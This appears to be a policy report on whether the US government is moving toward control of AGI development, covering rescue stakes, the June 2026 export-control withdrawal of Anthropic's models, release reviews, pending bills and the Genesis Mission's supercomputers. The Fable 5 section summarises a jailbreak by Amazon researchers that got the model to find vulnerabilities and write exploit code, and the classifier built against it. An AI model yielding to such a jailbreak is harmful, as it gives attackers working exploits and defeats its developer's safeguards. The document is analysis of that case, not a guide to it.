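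On balance, the critics are more persuasive about favoritism, but supporters are right that a small passive stake does not transfer control. A donated 5% stake in OpenAI would be a reason to watch how the government treated OpenAI's competitors, but poor evidence that the state was about to run AGI development.

### How a rescue could bring control

A developer that runs out of money could end up selling control along with its shares. In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to the risks in the global financial system. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". In circular financing, for example, a chipmaker might invest in a developer that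 spends the money on the chipmaker's chips, and it would lose both its investment and a customer if the developer failed.

Suppose Lakeside AI has promised cloud providers $40 billion a year for computing power, earns $25 billion a year from its customers and has $10 billion in the bank. Even before its other costs, it is short by $15 billion a year, so without new investment it will run out of money in about eight months. Investors have been covering the gap, but they stop when share prices fall. The Treasury offers $30 billion, enough for two years. In return it wants 80% of the votes, a new chief executive and the right to approve every training run until Lakeside repays the money. The board accepts because the alternative is bankruptcy.

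No official has seized anything in this example, so there may be no court case like the one over the steel mills. The change could also be as sudden as the AIG rescue.

The government would still need a legal source for the money. It could not repeat the AIG loan, because Congress changed the law in 2010 to limit the Federal Reserve's emergency loans to programs open to many borrowers. The Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital can support up to $200 billion in loans for 33 kinds of technology, including several kinds of chip production. But the office considers whether a borrower is creditworthy, according to Mason and colleagues, so its loans would suit a healthy supplier better than a failing developer. A large rescue would probably need a vote in Congress.

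A richer company could also buy a bankrupt developer's models and hire its staff, or creditors could take over and keep the service running. The Bank of England's figure concerns bonds issued by cloud companies, most of which have large profits from other businesses. If the cloud companies got into trouble, the government might rescue their lenders, which would give it no say over what models anyone trained.

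Officials and developers have both been wary in public of a government rescue. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might guarantee some of the borrowing for AI chips, then quickly withdrew the remark. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said there would be no federal bailout for AI. Such promises may not hold in a crisis, and a rescue is the most plausible way for a shareholding to lead to full state control, because a desperate company might accept terms it would otherwise refuse. Early signs would include a failed bond sale, a missed payment to a cloud provider or a developer's request for federal loan guarantees.

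### Terms that would make a stake a signpost

A useful test is whether a government that wanted only a share of the profits would ask for a given term. It would have little use for any of these:

- A veto over training runs or model releases, like the US Steel veto over plant closures. This would be the strongest sign, since it transfers a central decision directly.
- A copy of the model weights, or a right to take custody of them if the company breaks the agreement.
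- The power to choose the chief executive or most of the directors.
- Warrants that greatly enlarge the government's holding if the developer acts without approval.
- A right to decide which customers may use the most capable models.

A single government director would be weaker evidence, because an ordinary large investor might ask for a seat too. The evidence would be stronger if the director had access to technical plans and reported to a security agency. Promises to vote with the board, a fixed date for selling the shares, and an independent fund to hold them would be evidence against a takeover. A limit on the size of the holding, like the one in H.R. 7688, would be weaker evidence against one, since a golden share can be a tiny fraction of a company.

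Outsiders may struggle to find the terms of a government stake. There is no central public list of the government's holdings, and Roytburg found no securities filings for its stakes in private companies such as the magnet maker Vulcan Elements. The best place to look is the developer's charter, because a golden share normally has to appear there, which is how the US Steel veto became public. But a private loan agreement could give the government the same power without changing the charter.

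## Can the US government already block the release of an AI model?

The US government has already stopped a model release without owning any shares in the developer, though a veto over releases would be the most revealing term in a government shareholding. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, three days after their launch. The models stayed withdrawn for 19 days, until July 1, even though no statute clearly gives the government this power and a court might well have ruled against it.

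Release authority is the power to decide whether, when and to whom a developer makes a model available. The Cairo Review concludes from the June episode that governments and developers will now fight over this authority instead of ownership. Whoever controls release decides whether shareholders have any profit to share.

Suppose Lakeside AI spends $10 billion training a model that will earn $1 billion a month for a year, until rivals overtake it. If Lakeside releases the model on time, it earns $12 billion, a profit of $2 billion. If officials delay the release by three months and rivals still overtake the model on the original date, Lakeside earns only $9 billion and loses $1 billion. Officials who can impose or lift such a delay have a good deal of influence over the company's other decisions, including how it trains its next model.

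A government can have release authority to four degrees:

- **Notice.** The developer tells officials about a model before releasing it, and then does as it likes.
- **Early testing.** Officials can try the model before the public does. Anthropic and OpenAI have allowed this since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank.
- **Delay by request.** Officials ask the developer to wait or to limit who gets the model. The developer can refuse, though it may fear what happens next.
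- **Refusal with legal force.** The developer breaks the law if it goes ahead.

In June 2026 the government went through all but the first of these in less than four weeks.

### The executive order of June 2

Tech Policy Press reports that in the spring of 2026 some officials publicly compared their plan for reviewing AI models to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves new medicines. Others worried about American competitiveness. The White House called off a signing ceremony on May 21 and cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Trump signed the revised order privately on June 2.

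The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's own, would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had 60 days to set up a voluntary framework under which developers could show those models to the government early and work with it to choose the "trusted partners" who would get them next.

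Under the framework, the government could have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer released it to these partners. Public release comes after that, though the period is often described as the 30 days before public release. If Lakeside finished a covered model on March 1, the government could get access that day and the partners on March 31. The order sets no limit on how long the public might wait after that.

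The order also states that nothing in that section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This disclaimer covers only the framework, and a later clause preserves all the powers agencies hold under other laws, including export control.

Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, approved of the order's structure but thought it should have been mandatory. According to a separate article in Just Security, the administration could not lawfully have required permits without a statute, and the courts would quickly stop any attempt. But the government blocked a release ten days after the order was signed, and no court had time to stop it.

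### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on June 9. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organizations that use it to find and fix security flaws.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from accessing either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone.

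The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, that it understood officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration in which the method turned up a few minor, already known flaws.

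The method came from Amazon, which supplies much of Anthropic's computing power. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a report by Amazon researchers whose prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the letter went out. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, would not confirm this at a House hearing in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026), adding that the department had evaluated the risks of letting the model spread.

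Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was trivial. It gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including small, older ones of its own and a Chinese open-weight model, and all of them could do it. Anthropic said that applying the government's standard to everyone would halt nearly all new models. It also objected to the process, saying it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a law with clear and fair procedures.

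Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had an interest in that conclusion. But anyone with access to the models and the report could repeat its tests, while the government has published nothing that outsiders could check. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing group, agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

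Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It stops the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding work. On June 26 the government let a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic meanwhile promised the government expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued existing work. But The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that Commerce dropped the license requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, so the government probably gained some commitments from the dispute as well as a better classifier.

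Officials may have had evidence beyond the Amazon report. The Cairo Review says Chinese actors may have gained some access to Mythos, but doubts that this was the main reason for the controls. Nobody has published what Anthropic had to do to get the controls lifted, or who made the decision. It is also unclear whether the company's quarrel with the Pentagon played a part. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* found it hard to tell a safety decision from an attempt to crush a company the administration disliked.

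### Whether answering a question is an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a license for a particular kind of export. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to a legal analysis in Just Security. Commerce can issue them quickly. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export license applications, but Kessler told the House committee that nobody outside Commerce had to review the letter to Anthropic.

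The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identified two legal grounds in the letter: a regulation on exports for military-intelligence use, and a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

The regulation is a poor match for the letter. It concerns a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, whereas the letter also covered Canadians and Germans and named no intelligence use. The 2018 act fits the government's purpose better. But both apply only to exports, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on whether using a chatbot counts as an export.

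The argument depends on what counts as a "release". If a company in California gives controlled technology to a French engineer in its own office, the rules treat this as an export to France. But they cover only the release of "technology" or source code, and someone who asks Fable 5 a question gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules for the same reason.

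The Commerce Department could reply that foreigners can extract the technology through distillation, which means asking a model an enormous number of questions and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic would have trouble dismissing this reply, because it has often warned that Chinese developers do this to Claude. But the rules also exempt object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a patient engineer can work backward from it to the source code. If that possibility doesn't make object code an export, it is hard to see why distillation should make a chatbot's answers one.

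Rozenshtein, who also analyzed the Pentagon's threats against Anthropic, has suggested another theory, that a particular answer from a model might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop some other controlled item. But the letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers. The government's case is strongest when applied to foreign employees who work directly with the weights, because the weights are the technology.

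The company Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on June 23. The government lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the court with nothing to decide.

The export-control power also has a gap, since the government would need a different law or a cooperative company to keep a model from Americans. The letter did not cover US citizens or lawful residents, and Anthropic cut them off only because it could not tell them apart from other users. If Lakeside had already verified its users and earned 60% of its revenue from Americans, the same letter would cost it the other 40%, but the model would stay on sale to Americans.

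### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

The government got that cooperation from OpenAI two weeks later. OpenAI had planned to release its new model, GPT-5.6, to everyone on June 26. At the government's request, it offered only a preview to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" for users. On July 8, 12 days after the planned release, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

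OpenAI is not publicly known to have received a legal order. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says the company acted under pressure and the federal government vetted its partners, which goes further than OpenAI's own account. OpenAI said it was working with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases", so it evidently expected more of these reviews.

At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the voluntary path in the June order.

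### Is this a licensing system?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, thinks the US already has a "de facto AI model licensing system", as he calls it in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published by the legal outlet Lawfare. He makes the full argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. In his view, no single step amounts to licensing, but together the steps give the president control over the standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can use them.

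Writers with different politics reached the same conclusion earlier. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a center-right technology think tank, refers back to its early June prediction that the "voluntary" order would work as compulsory preapproval. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) concludes from the GPT-5.6 delay that the government was not singling out Anthropic.

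The argument that the government can already block a release is that developers effectively need a license. Under a license requirement, a company needs permission to do something and faces consequences for doing it without permission. After June, a developer with a very capable model had good reason to think that both conditions applied to releasing it. The framework that the June order called for was reportedly complete in early August, but the administration did not publish it. By mid-October, outsiders still did not know which models it covered or whether developers could share them with foreign governments.

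The public evidence, though, consists mostly of two cases from the same month, and in one of them the company agreed to wait. The framework also leaves out open models, whose developers publish the weights, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). That is a large exception because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off. Stratfor and the Cairo Review both warn that foreign customers may turn to Chinese open models if officials keep delaying American ones.

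The claim is right about the government's power but too generous in calling it a system. A real license would give developers several things they did not have in June:

- **Published criteria.** The threshold for a covered model is classified. There is some excuse for this. Training computation is the obvious public measure, but Tech Policy Press points out that developers can stay below any such limit with better algorithms or add abilities after the main training run.
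- **A deadline.** The 30 days in the June order limit only the government's head start over trusted partners. Nothing obliged officials to decide about Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 by a given date.
- **Written reasons and an appeal.** Officials had given Anthropic only verbal evidence when it switched the models off. It later reviewed the Amazon report with them, but it got the models back through negotiation and not through a formal appeal.
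- **Permission that lasts.** Anthropic had tested Fable 5's safeguards with the US government in the weeks before the launch, and lost the right to offer the model after three days.

Criteria matter particularly for jailbreaks, because no developer can prevent all of them. Take a classifier that stops a given technique 99% of the time. If each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is:

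1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Under a rule that any jailbreak justifies withdrawal, officials could therefore withdraw any model whenever they liked. Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use and how easy they are to find. The Amazon technique would presumably have scored low on the first criterion, since weaker models could do the same work.

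A future dispute between a developer and officials would test Conner's claim better than further argument. If the developer released a covered model over officials' objections and faced no consequences, the June cases would look improvised during a scare. A second export-control letter would largely settle the question in his favor.

### The White House Accord

The government's next big step was also formally voluntary. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's official term for all AI, under an order Trump signed the same day.) The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members, and refers vaguely to future laws or regulations, according to Basu (2026),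 *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force in early December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed to. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

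None of this lets an official stop a release. Each company hires its own auditor, and its own directors review the results. The accord is very weak evidence of a takeover, since a government could have signed it whether it wanted to leave the industry alone or was preparing to control it. The most suggestive detail is that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force. If the task force began choosing the auditors or receiving their reports before each launch, the accord would be much closer to a release review.

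### Three bills that would put the power into law

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals in Congress for doing openly what the Commerce Department did by letter. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None had become law by early December.

| Proposal | Main sponsor | How the state could stop a release | Reach inside the company |
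|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Rep. Lori Trahan | By blocking a model it considers dangerous | Lightest of the three, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | By withholding the approval that every advanced model would need | Evaluation before release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | By blocking a model it considers dangerous | Government evaluators working inside the company, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

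The difference between blocking and approving matters most when the regulator does nothing. Suppose Lakeside submits a model and the agency has too few staff to finish its review. If the agency only had the power to block releases, Lakeside could sell the model unless officials acted, but under the MONITOR Act it would have to wait for their approval. Unless the law also set a deadline, officials could then hold a model back without giving a reason or making a decision that Lakeside could challenge. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize what the administration already does.

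The SAFE AI draft would shift more control to the government, even though it does not require approval for every release. Unlike a rule about releases, a limit on capability growth would affect what a company trains. On-site evaluators would also see models that the company never intended to sell. The draft has one Republican sponsor, and even if Congress passed it, most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

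A statute can also reduce the government's power. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill would make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. That effect would be hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement in June that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. The passage of an AI release law would therefore be weak evidence, by itself, of whether the government is moving toward control of AGI development. A law that confined officials to published grounds and gave developers a quick appeal would leave the companies freer than they were in June.

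### Ordinary licensing and state direction

Supporters of licensing can fairly object that none of this resembles nationalization. American drug companies cannot sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, and aircraft makers need a certificate for each new design, yet private owners still make the main decisions about what to develop in both industries. Even in China, which requires developers to register models, the leading developers remain largely privately owned.

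The objection is right in principle, since a government that stops unsafe products is regulating, however strict it is. But AI regulation does not yet have much of what the comparison with drugs and aircraft assumes. Drug and aircraft regulators apply published standards and have decades of experience testing against them, while AI developers and officials have not yet agreed on how to measure a jailbreak.

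AI models also produce speech, which raises a constitutional problem that aircraft do not. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech but wants any licensing scheme to include free-speech protections either way. The James Madison Institute fears that whichever administration inherits a checkpoint for releases will use it as a political tool. In Conner's example, officials could secretly treat the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee.

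Another difference is that the reviewer may want an AI model for itself, whereas the Food and Drug Administration gains nothing by having a medicine that patients cannot get. The NSA decides which AI models count as covered, and the Cairo Review cites reports from early June that the agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. A model that finds unknown flaws in software is more useful to a spy agency while the software's defenders do not have it. Officials could therefore benefit from delaying a model's release even if they sincerely believed it was too dangerous to release.

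Officials begin to direct AI development when they use their power over releases for more than keeping harmful products off the market. Telling Lakeside to fix a jailbreak before launch is regulation, but they would be running part of its research if they told it to train a model for offensive cyber operations next, or made approval of the current model depend on that. No public evidence shows that the government has given any developer such an order. The closest case is Anthropic's promise of staff and computing power for "shared government priorities", but Anthropic offered those resources for security research and kept control of its training.

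The other clear break would be releasing a model only to the government. The June order already allows the government a head start of up to 30 days, and both Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 went to selected organizations before wider groups. A restricted release is weak evidence if the developer wanted it, as Anthropic did when it kept Mythos from the general public in April. The evidence is strong if the developer considers a model ready for sale and the government keeps using it while forbidding anyone else to use it. The length of the government's head start is worth tracking, particularly if officials stop giving an end date.

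## Is the Genesis Mission the start of a government-run AGI project?

Officials who can block a model's release still depend on a private company to train it. To train one itself, the government would need tens of thousands of AI chips, people who know how to use them, and guarded sites. The Department of Energy already has guarded sites and some of the world's fastest computers. Since November 2025 it has also led the Genesis Mission, a program to build an AI platform for science at its national laboratories. President Trump compared the program to the Manhattan Project at its launch, and that comparison made it an obvious candidate for the first stage of a state AGI project.

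### The laboratories and who runs them

The department has 17 national laboratories and, according to the trade news site ExecutiveGov, about 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff. The government pays for the laboratories and usually owns the sites and equipment, but contractors employ the staff and manage the work at all but one of them. A company set up by the University of Chicago runs Argonne, in Illinois. A partnership between the University of Tennessee and Battelle, a nonprofit research organization, runs Oak Ridge, in Tennessee.

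People who imagine a state AI project usually place it in the Department of Energy, partly because the department inherited the laboratories and weapons plants of the postwar Atomic Energy Commission. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia still design nuclear weapons, so the department has long combined advanced computing with secret work. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal also chose the department to run the AI evaluation program in their bill, S. 2938.

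The contracts matter as much as the guards and computers. The government could hire a frontier developer to run a laboratory, set its goals and control access to the results, while the researchers remained private employees. This would be a government-run project even if the government owned no part of the developer. The laboratories lack recent experience of training frontier models, which is concentrated in a few companies.

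### What the executive order requires

Trump signed the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) on November 24, 2025. It calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The comparison does not extend to methods, because Trump did not tell the Department of Energy to build one particular thing, take over an industry or work in secret.

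The mission's stated goals are faster scientific discovery, stronger national security, "energy dominance", a more productive workforce and a better return on public research spending. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) added a target of doubling the productivity and impact of American science. AGI is not among the goals. The closest is a promised "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization", a phrase broad enough to cover many kinds of AI work.

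To reach these goals, the department must build the American Science and Security Platform, a shared system. The platform must connect the laboratories' supercomputers and secure cloud services with federal scientific data, simulation tools, robotic laboratories and AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. It must also offer "domain-specific foundation models", which are large models trained on data from one field, such as materials science. The order does not require a general-purpose model, though the computers must support "large-scale model training".

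The security rules are fairly strict. The department has to vet everyone who uses the platform and make outside partners follow the rules on classified information, privacy and exports. The intellectual property rules are much more favorable to companies. Trump told the department to set clear policies on who may own, license and sell what the mission produces, and to protect trade secrets. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, by contrast, all fissile material became government property.

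Counting from the day Trump signed the order, the deadlines were these:

| Days | Date | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | January 23, 2026 | List at least 20 science and technology challenges (the president's science adviser then had 30 days to coordinate a longer list) |
| 90 | February 22, 2026 | Identify the computing, storage and networks available |
| 120 | March 24, 2026 | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add more |
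| 240 | July 22, 2026 | Review the laboratories' capacity for experiments directed by AI |
| 270 | August 21, 2026 | Seek to demonstrate an "initial operating capability" for at least one challenge |
| 1 year | November 24, 2026 | Report to the president, then again every year |

Public documents show some of the work on the early tasks. The department started with 26 challenges and had 33 by November, according to *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (Department of Energy, 2026). A March presentation by the Department of Energy (2026) included a timeline of the laboratories' main supercomputers up to 2033. July slides from the Department of Energy (2026) described how an Argonne-led consortium was labeling and organizing laboratory data so that researchers and AI agents could find and reuse it.

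### Did the platform work by August 2026?

The department showed the platform a month early but did not publicly declare that it had reached the initial capability. On July 22, after several delays, it played a demonstration video at a summit in Washington. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) reported that some of the audience were disappointed that it was a recording. Brian Spears, the mission's technical director, told the audience, "We have a platform with a capital 'P' here today."

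The video showed a scientist choosing an AI model, generating an access key and starting work without waiting for a purchase order. Users could also access laboratory datasets and simulation agents, and connect their own tools. Gina Tourassi, an Oak Ridge official, said her team had worked mainly on a single login for all partner institutions, which she described as both a technical and an administrative problem. That work is useful, but it is very different from training a frontier model.

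Around the same time, the Department of Energy launched the American Science Cloud as the shared platform, according to GovCIO Media & Research (2026). The department's *The Genesis Mission Platform* describes the system's purpose but does not announce an initial operating capability. Lux, the first supercomputer bought for the mission, was not due to take funded projects until October, according to StorageReview's *AMD's Lux Becomes the First Genesis Mission Supercomputer*.

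The video could count as success, since the order required the department only to "seek to demonstrate" the capability, and only if money was available. A stricter test would be whether a research team used the platform on one of the listed challenges by August 21, and the department has published no such result. Either way, the deadline is nearly useless as a sign of an AGI project, because a science program would have needed the same platform.

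### A small budget spread over many projects

The Genesis Mission started without new funding, according to notes by Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, who says it redirected the Department of Energy's resources toward AI for science. The first $320 million came in December 2025 from that year's tax law and other existing appropriations, according to the department's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025). Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads the mission, told a House hearing that the money would start the cloud platform and the model consortium, FedScoop reported. Griffin (2026), in *DOE's Genesis Mission Aims to Double American Science Output With AI*, lists $150 million from Congress for AI models and $115 million for the department's nuclear weapons agency.

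In March 2026 the department offered $293 million for research teams. Lockwood again counts this as existing money. The department received more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks, and by late July it had allocated $250 million to 278 teams, an average of about $900,000 each. The largest award, $60 million over three years, was for designing and building nuclear facilities faster. In October another $159 million went to second-phase projects, Graham (2026) reported in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*.

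At the July summit, the White House announced a much larger sum, more than $5 billion in commitments from more than 15 agencies, including NASA and the Department of Agriculture (*Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). The total is the administration's own, and agencies are contributing datasets and research facilities as well as grants. Even if all of it were new cash, it would be about 1.4% of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent on capital projects in 2025.

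Scientists have worried that the mission is taking money from other research. Gil disputed reports of this in an interview described in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). The funding matters to the AGI question because a project that officials considered decisive for the country's future would probably get a large appropriation of its own, as atomic energy did from 1942. Genesis has instead grown mostly by relabeling and combining existing programs.

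### What the companies provide

Twenty-four companies signed memoranda of understanding with the department in December 2025. These record an intention to work together and leave the details to later contracts, according to the news aggregator Particle News. Google DeepMind offered laboratory researchers its tools for science, and OpenAI wanted to expand the laboratories' access to its models.

The department set up a consortium for its partners in February 2026. By October, 11 companies had promised $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. The other eight, including Anthropic and Google, promised the remaining $700 million. The department's total had risen to $2.5 billion by late November.

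These are credits for using a model, not cash payments. If Lakeside AI, the invented developer from earlier examples, gives the laboratories $100 million in credits, scientists can send its model $100 million worth of questions at a price Lakeside has set. Lakeside can keep the weights on its own servers and may win some long-term customers. The government can use the model but gains no power over what Lakeside trains next.

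*Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* (Host, 2026) describes the acquisition strategy as unprecedented because it depends less on ordinary contracts. The strategy also makes the department dependent on companies that could contribute less next year. A government preparing to take control might still find the arrangement useful, since it would learn how each developer works and which laboratories could use that developer's models. But the companies are contributing voluntarily, and several sell the chips or models the mission uses.

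### The machines at Oak Ridge and Argonne

Lux, at Oak Ridge, is the mission's first dedicated supercomputer and the only one the department has announced as deployed. It has just over 4,000 AMD chips and came 14th in the November 2026 edition of the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. AMD is paying part of the cost. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility runs Lux for the department and reserves half of the machine's time for the Genesis Mission. The other half goes to paying customers and to AMD's own development and testing.

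Argonne National Laboratory is due to get two machines with Nvidia chips, Equinox and Solstice. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* lists Equinox at 10,000 chips, with delivery in 2026, and Solstice at 100,000. Oracle also agreed to let government scientists use some of its existing AI computers immediately. An undated Argonne page describes both new systems as "in the planning stages", and the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Genesis Mission* describes them as still in early development. A larger machine, Discovery, should follow in 2028 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, according to the lab's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE's newest AI supercomputers*.

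Energy Secretary Chris Wright has said that the government will not design or build the biggest machines, according to GovCIO Media & Research. Private companies will therefore have a say in how the laboratories use them. The terms for Solstice are especially vague. Lockwood found it unclear who was paying for the machine or what science it was for.

The department has not announced a frontier model trained on any laboratory machine. The models it describes are specialized. For example, GridFM 2.0, led by Brookhaven National Laboratory, should be able to simulate up to a billion scenarios for the electric grid in 24 hours. Scientists who need a general-purpose model can use one through the platform.

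Lux could train a large model slowly. Its chips can together perform 20 exaflops, or 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, in the number format used for AI training. Suppose a training run achieves 40% of that, a reasonable rate for a well-run system. To reach 10²⁶ operations, the size at which S. 2938 would begin to cover a model, the whole machine would need:

10²⁶ ÷ (2 × 10¹⁹ × 0.4) = 12.5 million seconds ≈ 145 days

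The mission has only half of Lux's time, so the run would take about 290 days and leave no time for other projects. A team that started in October 2026 would finish in summer 2027.

### How Solstice compares with a private data center

Electric power is a rough but convenient way to compare the laboratories with private developers. The department had not disclosed Solstice's power use as of May 2026, according to the news site gentic.news, so the figure has to come from the chips. A standard Nvidia rack of 72 Blackwell chips, the type the department announced, draws about 120 kilowatts, including the ordinary processors and networking inside it. The power for each chip is then:

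120 kilowatts ÷ 72 = 1.67 kilowatts

For the whole of Solstice:

100,000 × 1.67 kilowatts = 167,000 kilowatts = 167 megawatts

The largest AI data center in operation in September 2026 was Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceX. The research group Epoch AI, in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, estimated its computing equipment at 946 megawatts, not counting cooling. Solstice would have:

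167 ÷ 946 ≈ 18% of that power

The result depends on which chip Solstice uses. The same gentic.news article describes Solstice as using Vera Rubin chips, Nvidia's next generation, which draw more power. If each chip needed twice as much power, Solstice would use about 333 megawatts, or 35% of Colossus 2's power. Power is also an imperfect guide to performance, since newer chips do more computation per watt.

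Both figures make the laboratories look stronger than they are, because they compare a planned system, Solstice, with Colossus 2, which is already running. The chips in Lux draw about 5.6 megawatts at 1.4 kilowatts each, or 0.6% of the power of Colossus 2. SpaceX and its competitors will also have built more by the time Solstice opens.

A machine does not have to be the world's largest to train a powerful model, though. Solstice would have 25 times as many chips as Lux. If those chips were only as fast and efficient as Lux's, Solstice could perform 10²⁶ operations in about six days and 17 times that many in 100 days. It could therefore support serious AI development if officials gave all of it to one team. If they instead divided its 100,000 chips equally among the mission's 297 projects, each team would get only about 340.

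### A science program or a future home for frontier training

Most of what the department has done so far looks like a science program that buys or borrows AI from industry. Gil has called AI and quantum computers "the new scientific instruments of our time" and compared them with telescopes and microscopes (Nuwer, 2026, *Darío Gil*). The program's challenges are similarly practical, and include childhood cancer, the electric grid, longer-lasting bridges and buildings, and 150 petabytes of data from space missions. A government trying to build AGI quickly would have little reason to divide the money among hundreds of teams or sell half of Lux's time.

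The other reading is that Genesis is building an institution that could later host frontier training, whatever its founders intend. Verdict reported that Solstice and Equinox are designed to train and run large frontier models. The machines will use essentially the same chips and software as commercial developers. The platform already gives officials a system for vetting users, a network linking the laboratories and working relationships with most of the leading AI companies. A later president could redirect all of this much faster than they could build it from nothing.

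This second reading explains Solstice better, because a machine of that size, announced with no clear scientific purpose, makes more sense if the department wants the option of training very large models. But the department announced Solstice in October 2025, a month before Trump created the mission, so it is weak evidence of what the mission is for. Nvidia and Oracle also had commercial reasons to want a large government showcase.

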